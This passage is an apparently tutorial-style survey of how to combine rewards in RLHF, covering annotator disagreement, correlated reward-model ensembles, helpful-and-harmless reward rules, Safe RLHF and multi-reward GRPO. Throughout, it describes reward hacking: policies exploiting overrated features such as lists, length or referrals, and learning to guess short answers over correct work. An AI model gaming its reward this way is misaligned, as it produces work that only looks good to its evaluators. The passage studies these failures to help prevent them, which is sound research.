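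In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) argues for the Nash product. He starts with a utilitarian who imagines that she could be anybody. She averages over the people she might be and, for each of them, over what might happen. Garrabrant keeps the ordinary average over events but uses a geometric average over people. His series *Geometric Rationality* connects this idea to other methods that maximise an expected logarithm, arguably including Bayesian updating.

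The Nash product has the advantage that nobody gains influence by reporting utilities on a larger scale. It can also reconcile the other two rules. If we divide the 60 annotators' utilities by 7 and those of the other 40 by 3, the balanced answer is worth 1 to everyone and has both the highest average and the highest minimum of the three answers.

A common objection is that geometric averaging can make a group prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose two people want the same concert ticket, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either person makes the product of their utilities 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. The coin toss seems fair, but no group that maximises expected utility could strictly prefer it to both outcomes, so Garrabrant has to reject one of Harsanyi's axioms. The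 product also fails when utilities are negative, since two people who are both badly off would have a positive product. And if we could compare how much people suffer, ignoring the scale of their utilities would discard important information.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* defends the sum by arguing that if an option maximises a sum with positive weights, no other option can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The Nash product has the same property when everyone's utility is positive, so this argument doesn't favour the sum over the product. The Nash product seems more suitable when we know only people's preferences and each person has a clear fallback, such as the chatbot declining to answer. The sum is more suitable when we can compare the stakes, as with the grant for poorer students.

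### Training on the disagreement

Engineers often resolve disagreements between annotators by majority vote before training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the alternatives in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters of the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreements in five ways.

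| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement would have removed most of the responses, so its poor result may only reflect a lack of data. But the number of training examples doesn't explain all the results. Averaging leaves one score per response, as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average can show that a response is mildly toxic, while a majority vote discards the minority's scores.

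Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that giving disputed comparisons less weight helps, but the two studies used different data and measured different things. Neither measured whether the minority was satisfied with the result. Ali and colleagues scored toxicity with an AI model, after checking that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so they judged every model by a single standard.

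They also found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Agreement within each group was modest, so training one model per demographic group would still hide much of the disagreement.

A majority can also be wrong about a question that does have an answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument from earlier hate speech research that the majority vote may be systematically wrong when few of the annotators belong to the group a statement targets. Members of that group may recognise a slur that others miss. Their votes should then get more weight, but a method that estimates reliability from agreement could reduce it.

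Some newer methods avoid a single pooled reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models each annotator's reward function as a weighted sum of a few shared ones, then selects a jury from these simulated annotators. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, which uses maximin in policy training, among methods that prioritise the worst-off group.

These methods need good models of people in the minority, who may be the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators did better for those who agreed with the others. More labels from an annotator were not significantly associated with better predictions. The study is correlational, but it suggests that collecting more labels from people with unusual views may not be enough to represent them well.

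## Several reward models trained on similar data

A company can fit several reward models to its annotators' comparisons, or ask several language models to judge each answer. We can call anything that scores answers a critic. A company might add a second critic to catch the first one's mistakes, but critics that share training data, architecture or pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) tend to make the same mistakes.

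In the extreme case, the second critic is an exact copy of the first. Adding the two rewards gives 2r, and exp(2r/β) is the same as exp(r/(β/2)), so the copy has the same effect as halving β. For the shop's chatbot with β = 1, using five copies instead of one raises the target probability of the excellent answer from 21% to 97%. Each copy makes the evidence look stronger without adding information about the answers. It also increases the critic's weight relative to any other reward in the sum.

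### How much several critics are worth

Real critics are somewhere between copies and independent judges. Suppose critic i gives an answer the score q + eᵢ, where q is the answer's true quality and eᵢ is a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance σ². If the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ, the average of n critics' errors has the variance

(n × σ² + n × (n − 1) × ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

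The average of m independent critics would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Critics | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 4.17 | 1.90 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Five reward models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding fifteen more barely helps. Five with a correlation of 0.5 are worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

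Multiplying the critics' likelihoods as if they were independent overstates the evidence about q. Raising the product to the power 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), from the same formula, corrects this exactly. For five critics with ρ = 0.8, the power is 0.24. This is tempering again, but with a power based on ρ, which we can measure.

Suppose the true quality of answers has mean 0 and variance 1, each reward model's error also has variance 1, and every reward model gives a particular answer 2 points. The best estimate of that answer's quality is 1.0 with one reward model, 1.67 with five whose errors are independent, and 1.09 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding the five scores would give the answer a reward of 10.

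### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error when it differed from the majority label.

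The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

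More sophisticated voting methods hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli fitted them using the correct answers. The nine models were also equivalent to about two judges on a test where they chose the better of two responses.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences, and this explained only 7% to 14% of the gap. But that adjustment can't show whether the models were wrong in the same way or gave the same reasonable minority reading.

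### Where agreement means least

Disagreement between critics reveals only the errors that they don't share. If every critic overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better and the critics were right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this holds for any shared error that varies between answers, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error.

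Agreement between reward models is more informative near their training data, because the annotators' comparisons limit what each model can get wrong there. Training a policy moves it towards answers unlike any the annotators saw, where the scores depend on how the reward models extrapolate.

Suppose annotators compared summaries of 50 to 100 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models trained on these comparisons learn that each extra word is worth between 0.019 and 0.021 points, so they score a 500-word summary 7.6 to 8.4 points above a 100-word one. The scores are close because all five models extend the same trend. But the annotators never compared summaries that long, and readers might hate them, so the models' agreement is not evidence that long summaries are better.

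### Experiments with ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human annotators to label pairs of answers, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. All five models learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of their scoring layer.

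The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With the flipped labels, only the average of the three rules still led to reward hacking at large n.

In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reward across the models or penalizing the variance of their rewards reduced reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent reward hacking, which noticeably lowered the final score.

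Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using mostly human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

The reward models' scores differed more on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore share part of the overrating.

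Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. Summaries selected by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that had the same pretraining, and to 90.0% with five that had different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better under a second judge that had not seen those preferences, but its results showed more reward hacking.

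Even the most varied ensembles had weaknesses that their members shared. About 8% of answers in the preference data were written as lists, compared with roughly 50% after training for helpfulness, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

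*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, which leaves only one network to run. This relies on the models having started from the same pretrained network, because parameter values between those of the trained models work well only in that case. The method therefore can't use differences in pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

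In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study ensembles of reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the process's average reward model would produce. That policy is ideal if the average model is correct, but if the average model overrates padded answers, the policy will produce too many of them, however many models the ensemble contains.

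Afrin and Shihab study what happens when a program picks the answer with the highest average score from several critics out of K answers. The critics tend to overrate the chosen answer. If the average error has variance v and light tails, the expected overrating is at most √(2v × log K). With 32 answers and a standard deviation of 1 for each critic's error, this limit is 2.6 points for one critic, 1.2 for five independent critics, and 2.4 for five critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

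They also tested five judges on school maths problems, with 32 attempts per problem from a very small language model. About 37% of the test problems had a correct attempt, but choosing the attempt with the highest average score found one for only 10%. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge, and the averaged scores also overrated the chosen attempts less. None of the other rules they tried, including taking the minimum score and weighting judges by their correlations, was reliably better at picking correct answers than the plain average. In a related test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

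### What each rule assumes about errors

Suppose three reward models score two answers to which the reference model gives equal probability. All three give the first answer 3 points, but they give the second 6, 4 and 1. With β = 1, the rules for combining these scores lead to very different policies.

| Rule | Steady answer | Disputed answer | Probability of the disputed answer | What the rule assumes |
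|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 11 | 88% | Each critic adds separate evidence |
| Average | 3 | 3.67 | 66% | Errors are as often too high as too low |
| Average minus half the variance | 3 | 1.56 | 19% | Disagreement is a sign of overrating |
| Minimum | 3 | 1 | 12% | At least one critic is not overrating the answer |
| Log of the average exponentiated score | 3 | 5.03 | 88% | One critic is right, but we don't know which |

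Summing the rewards multiplies their exponentials. Averaging also multiplies them, but first raises each to the power 1/n, where n is the number of reward models, so adding a copy of every model would not change the result. Averaging is a sensible default when the models have similar accuracy. If a sum also includes rewards for other qualities, averaging the rewards for each quality first keeps the number of models from affecting how much that quality counts.

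We get the last row of the table by conditioning on an imagined success event when we are unsure which critic is right. As with the robot's gamble, one very high score outweighs a low one, so caution about answers the critics disagree on has to come from another source, such as the knowledge that training selects for overrated answers. The minimum and the variance penalty both add that caution, but neither helps when all the critics overrate an answer by the same amount.

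Taking the minimum also works only if the critics' scores share a zero point. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so one critic's scores could all be 5 points lower than the others', and the minimum would then depend on that critic alone. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in every comparison close to zero. The average doesn't have this problem, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer wins. In their tests, the average was usually the best method or close to it, although the minimum did slightly better with the smallest models on summaries.

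### Using correlation during training

Two methods from 2026 measure the correlation between rewards while the policy trains. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) first put every reward on a common scale, using its mean and standard deviation across a batch of answers. They then "whiten" the rewards, which means transforming them into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the originals, and add these components with the chosen weights. For two rewards with weights a and b and correlation ρ, this is equivalent to adding the original scaled rewards with the weights

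½ × ((a + b)/√(1 + ρ) + (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)) and ½ × ((a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ))

If a and b are equal, the second term is zero and both rewards keep equal weights. The method then rescales the total, so whitening has no effect. Whitening also has no effect with any number of equally correlated critics with equal weights, which is the case where the formula for the effective number applies.

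If two highly correlated rewards have different weights, whitening can make the smaller weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the weights after whitening are 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the second reward down. This happened when Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy and format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They recommend merging near-duplicate reward models or leaving them unwhitened.

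One experiment compared the method with GDPO, which normalises each reward within each prompt's group of answers, on a tool-calling task. With three rewards, the method achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO and did better in all seven runs. With four rewards, it achieved 3.9% more. But accuracy on new problems did not improve, and with four rewards it was about 3 percentage points lower. The method also normalises rewards differently from GDPO, so the gain in training reward may not come from whitening.

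Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the sum of the rewards alone and change what GRPO divides it by. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on both the correlations and the scales of the rewards. CorrGRPO uses only the correlations:

(total reward − group mean) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For n rewards with a common correlation, the result is the average reward's distance from its group mean, multiplied by the square root of the effective number. Five rewards with a common correlation of 0.8 therefore produce updates less than half as large as those from five uncorrelated rewards with the same average.

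However, this changes only the size of the update for each prompt, not its direction. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO doesn't change the relative weights of the rewards. If three near-copies of one reward outweigh a fourth reward under GRPO, they still do under CorrGRPO.

Averaged over four coding tests, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 51.5% of problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 47.3% after training with GRPO. Three smaller models gained between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points. On tool calling, three models gained between 1.8 and 2.7 points. With one reward, CorrGRPO amounts to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so some of the benefit may come from dropping that division and not from the correlations.

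### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Both methods use the correlation between the rewards themselves, but the effective number of critics depends on the correlation between their errors. Good critics should have correlated scores, because they are measuring the same thing. If errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between two critics' scores is

(variance of quality + ρσ²) / (variance of quality + σ²)

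These two pairs of critics have the same correlation between their scores.

| | Accurate pair | Inaccurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of each critic's error | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between scores | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effective number of critics | 2 | 1.14 |

A method that uses only the scores can't distinguish critics that agree because they share errors from critics that agree because they are both right. It may therefore discount two independent critics that are both right. Rewards can also be correlated because of how engineers define them. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling task, the format and length rewards were zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero, so the rewards were correlated regardless of their errors.

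Measuring the correlation between errors requires an outside measure of quality, such as expert labels or a program that checks answers. If that measure is noisy, subtracting it from every critic's score adds the same noise to every apparent error. With a noise variance of 0.2, the accurate pair's errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.

Afrin and Shihab show that two measures can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the critics' errors. We calculate one critic's errors using the first measure and the other's using the second, and the measures' noise then cancels out of the covariance on average. Finding two such measures is difficult. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families as measures of quality, their rank correlation was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers.

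## Training a model to be both helpful and harmless

Critics should usually agree when they judge the same quality, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. HH-RLHF is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. On this dataset, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that a reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness ranked only 26% of reply pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If someone asks for something dangerous, a full answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and a refusal does the reverse.

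When we add the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer can make up for being harmful by being extremely helpful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the goal of answers that are good in every respect and derives rewards that would achieve it when added.

### From a goal to a reward

Take one quality first, and let G be the event that an answer is good. The goal is to sample from the reference policy, conditioned on G:

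target(y) ∝ reference(y) × p(G | y)^(1/β)

With β at 1 this is Bayes' rule. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty aims for the reference policy times exp(u/β), so the two match if

u(y) = log p(G | y)

The next step is to get p(G | y) from a reward model. This would be easy if annotators had labelled single answers as good or bad, but comparisons leave an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference answer for each prompt and define a good answer as one that people would prefer to it. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability as σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid and r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The reward for training is

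u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

The unknown constant is part of both r(y) and r_ref, so it cancels.

With several qualities, the event becomes a logical AND: the answer is helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgments of different qualities are independent. The probability of the AND is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂(y) − r₂,ref) + …

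### Multiplying odds or multiplying probabilities

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r − r_ref) equals the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer beats the reference answer. Adding raw rewards therefore multiplies odds, which can grow without limit, while adding the transformed rewards multiplies probabilities, which cannot exceed one.

Suppose one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 0.999 chance. Their odds are 99 and 999, so with β at 1, raw rewards give the second answer about ten times as much weight. The transformed rewards give it only 1.01 times as much. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the factor of ten would mostly amplify noise. The two rules hardly differ for poor answers, because going from a 0.01 chance to 0.02 roughly doubles both the odds and the probability.

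Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 0.45 chance on one and a 0.99 chance on the other. The odds multiply to 81 for both answers, so their summed raw rewards are equal. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed rewards favour the more balanced first answer by 1.8 to 1.

A customer might ask the shop's chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chatbot could give a detailed answer with exact quantities, give a careful answer about what to avoid and why, or refuse. The table assumes that these three responses are equally likely before training and that β is 1.

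| Answer | Chance of being helpful | Chance of being harmless | Probability, raw rewards added | Probability, transformed rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.99 | 0.10 | 38% | 13% |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 55% | 84% |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 0.99 | 7% | 3% |

The choice of reference answer controls how much each reward counts, as a weight does in an ordinary sum. If we pick a reference answer that is 2 points more helpful, the detailed answer's chance of beating it on helpfulness falls only to 0.93, but the careful answer's falls to 0.35. The detailed answer's probability then rises from 13% to 25%. With raw rewards, changing the reference answer would make no difference.

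A low β weakens the flattening. In Wang and colleagues' combined training runs, β ranged from about 0.014 to 0.11, which raises each probability to a power between about 9 and 70. At a power of 70, an answer with a probability of 0.95 on each quality gets about 1,900 times as much weight as one with 0.9 on each.

### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues used 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's data. They fitted the reward models to half of each set and kept the other half for training the policy. The reward models were small T5-base networks with 220 million parameters each, and the policy was PaLM 2 XXS, a very small version of a Google language model. They first trained the policy to imitate the preferred replies in the helpfulness data, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm,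 at several strengths of the KL penalty.

They first trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, a refusal would be too easy to beat, so they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and fitted a model to predict the 85th percentile of their rewards. Two models judged the results, a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences and a PaLM 2 model given only a written instruction. Both preferred the policies trained on transformed rewards at every distance from the starting model.

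The transformation also reduced two behaviors that raw rewards had encouraged: writing answers as lists, which the helpfulness model overrated, and telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, which the harmlessness model overrated.

The transformation has two parts, subtracting the reference reward and applying the log-sigmoid, and neither helped alone in tests on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference reward changes nothing in theory, and it made no difference in practice. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw reward did worse than no transformation. This is the same as using a reference reward of zero for every prompt. If zero is too high for a prompt, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and has no effect. If zero is too low, training stops improving answers that are still poor.

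The experiment compared the sum of the transformed helpfulness and harmlessness rewards with weighted sums of the raw rewards, using nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer won if the larger T5 model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

Best-of-n sampling, with up to 191 answers, gives the cleanest evidence about combining rewards. With a single reward, the transformation keeps answers to the same prompt in the same order, so it can't change which one comes first. Any difference must therefore come from how the two rewards combine. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum, which used equal weights. It also won more often in PPO, where the best weight on helpfulness was 0.6 and the helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile. The gap widened as the policies moved further from the starting model, because using the raw sum began to lead to reward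 hacking.

Some of this advantage comes from the way they defined winning. The winning condition, like the rule, is a logical AND, and in the best-of-n test its thresholds were the same medians that served as reference answers. However, they chose the baseline's weight by its performance on the evaluation, which favours the baseline. The judge of the combined runs, like Eisenstein and colleagues' judge, was trained on the same preferences as the reward models and may have shared their mistakes. The results are good evidence that the rule works as derived for small models, but we can't infer from them how much it would help a current one.

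### When the judgments are not independent

We can use separate reward models to estimate what share of people would find an answer helpful and what share would find it harmless, but not what share would find it both. If each figure is 60%, the share who would find it both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

| | Both | Only helpful | Only harmless | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people approve of both | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
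| Independent judgments | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| As little overlap as possible | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

In general, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The product is only one value in this range. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it has a language model estimate the probability of meeting each objective and multiplies the estimates.

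The independence assumption concerns the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments of one fixed answer. It fails when a single feature of that answer drives both judgments. The disagreement between reward models in HH-RLHF shows that helpful answers tend to be harmful, but this is a pattern across answers, so it doesn't by itself violate the assumption.

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked door without a key, and the chatbot explains. Annotators who picture a person locked out of their own home find the explanation helpful and harmless. Those who picture a burglar may find it neither, if they think a helpful assistant would have asked a question first. This example gives the top row of the table. For the bottom row, suppose an answer about a medicine mentions a dose in passing. Annotators who notice the dose find the answer more useful but more dangerous, while those who miss it find it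 safe but vague.

Reward models can also link the two qualities internally. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with the two qualities were shared. Copying these neurons' activity into a model trained on both qualities moved its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. The experiments didn't measure whether people's judgments of the two qualities in a given answer are independent, but they suggest that even if those judgments were, two reward models could misread the same feature and so make related errors.

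Dependence between the qualities matters little when every probability is close to 0 or 1. In Wang and colleagues' example, the balanced answer has between a 0.8 and a 0.9 chance of being good on both qualities, and the unbalanced one has between 0.44 and 0.45, so the balanced answer is better however the qualities depend on each other. But dependence can change the ranking in other cases. An answer with a 0.6 chance on each quality has a product of 0.36, and one with chances of 0.45 and 0.9 has a product of 0.41, so multiplying ranks the second higher. That ranking could be wrong, because the second answer's true chance of being good on both is at most 0.45, while the first's could be as high as 0.6. The range of possible values also widens with the number of qualities. For ten qualities with a 0.9 chance each, the product is 0.35, but the true chance of being good on all ten could be anywhere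 from 0 to 0.9.

We could measure the dependence between helpfulness and harmlessness by asking the same people to judge both qualities of the same answers. With enough of these labels, an engineer could train a reward model directly on whether an answer is both helpful and harmless, without assuming that the two are independent.

### Harmlessness as a limit

Another approach is to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare answers on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. Separating the questions raised the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with each other from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness.

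The harmlessness data train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Ordinary comparisons would leave its zero arbitrary, but the safe and unsafe labels place zero at the boundary between them. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary, so it serves the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' reference answer. Training then solves

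maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0

where R is the helpfulness reward and d is an adjustable safety margin. In practice, the policy trains on R − λ × C. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum of raw rewards, so with a KL penalty the constrained optimum is still a product of exponentiated rewards. The engineer chooses a limit on harm, which is easier to explain than a weight, and training finds the weight that meets the limit.

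The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. In the example of the chatbot's three answers about cleaning products, with β at 1, no safety margin, and the boundary answer as the harmlessness reference, the average cost reaches zero when λ is about 0.94. The chatbot then gives the detailed answer 44% of the time, although 90% of people would call that answer harmful. A larger margin would lower that percentage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and presents a method intended to guarantee this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

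Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round included new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers, so the improvements can't all be due to the constraint.

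They also compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ, according to GPT-4. This is a little surprising, since some fixed weight should have the same optimum. Perhaps the best weight lay between those they tried, or changing the weight during training helped the policy get closer to the optimum.

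### Later tests and relatives

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation with a single reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. After adjusting for length, the model trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of the comparisons, and the one trained on transformed rewards won 48%. So the transformation prevented most of the damage, but the model was no better than before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking also still occurred, since the reward used in training kept rising while the win rate fell.

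A plain sigmoid of the same kind of difference, without the logarithm, did much better, winning 71%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because extreme values destabilise the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. The logarithm matters, though, when combining qualities. A sum of plain sigmoids is the expected number of qualities on which an answer is good, so an answer certain to be good on one quality and bad on the other ties with one that has a 0.5 chance on each. Summing log-sigmoids instead ranks answers by the product of the probabilities, which is 0 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. Fu and colleagues' experiment had only one reward, so it doesn't test how to combine them.

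In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow a similar curve from economics, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. They doubled harmlessness rewards below zero, replaced those above zero with log(r + 1), and added the raw helpfulness reward. In tests with Gemma 2B on Anthropic's data, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. They compared it only with an equally weighted sum, so weighting the two rewards differently might have achieved some of the gain. They also used a threshold of zero for every prompt, which hurt results in Wang and colleagues' ablation, so whether each prompt needs its own reference answer may depend on the reward model.

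OpenAI has used a more direct form of AND in a widely used product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe part of the safety training of GPT-5. One model scores an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so it conflicts less with the safety score than it does in Anthropic's data.

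Using the product of the helpfulness and safety scores as the reward ranks answers in the same order as using the sum of their logarithms, but it leads to a different policy. With a KL penalty and β at 1, an answer's weight is the exponential of its reward, so a worthless answer has a weight of exp(0), or 1, and a perfect one has a weight of only about 2.7. For the weight to equal helpfulness × safety, the reward would have to be the logarithm of the product, and an answer with a safety score of zero would then never appear.

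Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with this method and one to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe and 87% of the second's. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the second's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the models learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning and neither was trained on the sum of the scores.

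In all these experiments, the rewards were graded scores, so the log-sigmoid could change the relative gaps between them. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that when two rewards are each either 0 or 1, applying the same transformation to both gives exactly the same GRPO updates as adding the untransformed rewards.

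## Training for correct and short answers at once

Suppose a maths tutor program earns one point for a correct answer and one point for a short answer. If we add the points, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Li and colleagues study language models trained with GRPO on summed rewards like this. They call correctness the primary reward and brevity the auxiliary reward.

### Why guessing wins

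In the paper's simplified model, the program has three options for each problem. It can give up, which earns nothing. It can guess, which always gives a short answer that is correct with probability η. Or it can work the problem out, which gives a short correct answer with probability η and otherwise gives a long answer that is correct with probability ρ.

With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, guessing has the higher average total.

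| Option | Correct | Short | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Work it out | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The difference is (1 − η) × (1 − ρ), which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below one. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of guessing towards one, whatever the program did at first. The theorem describes the average update, without sampling noise. It applies to every rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably, gives more for one success than for none, and gives at least as much for two as for one.

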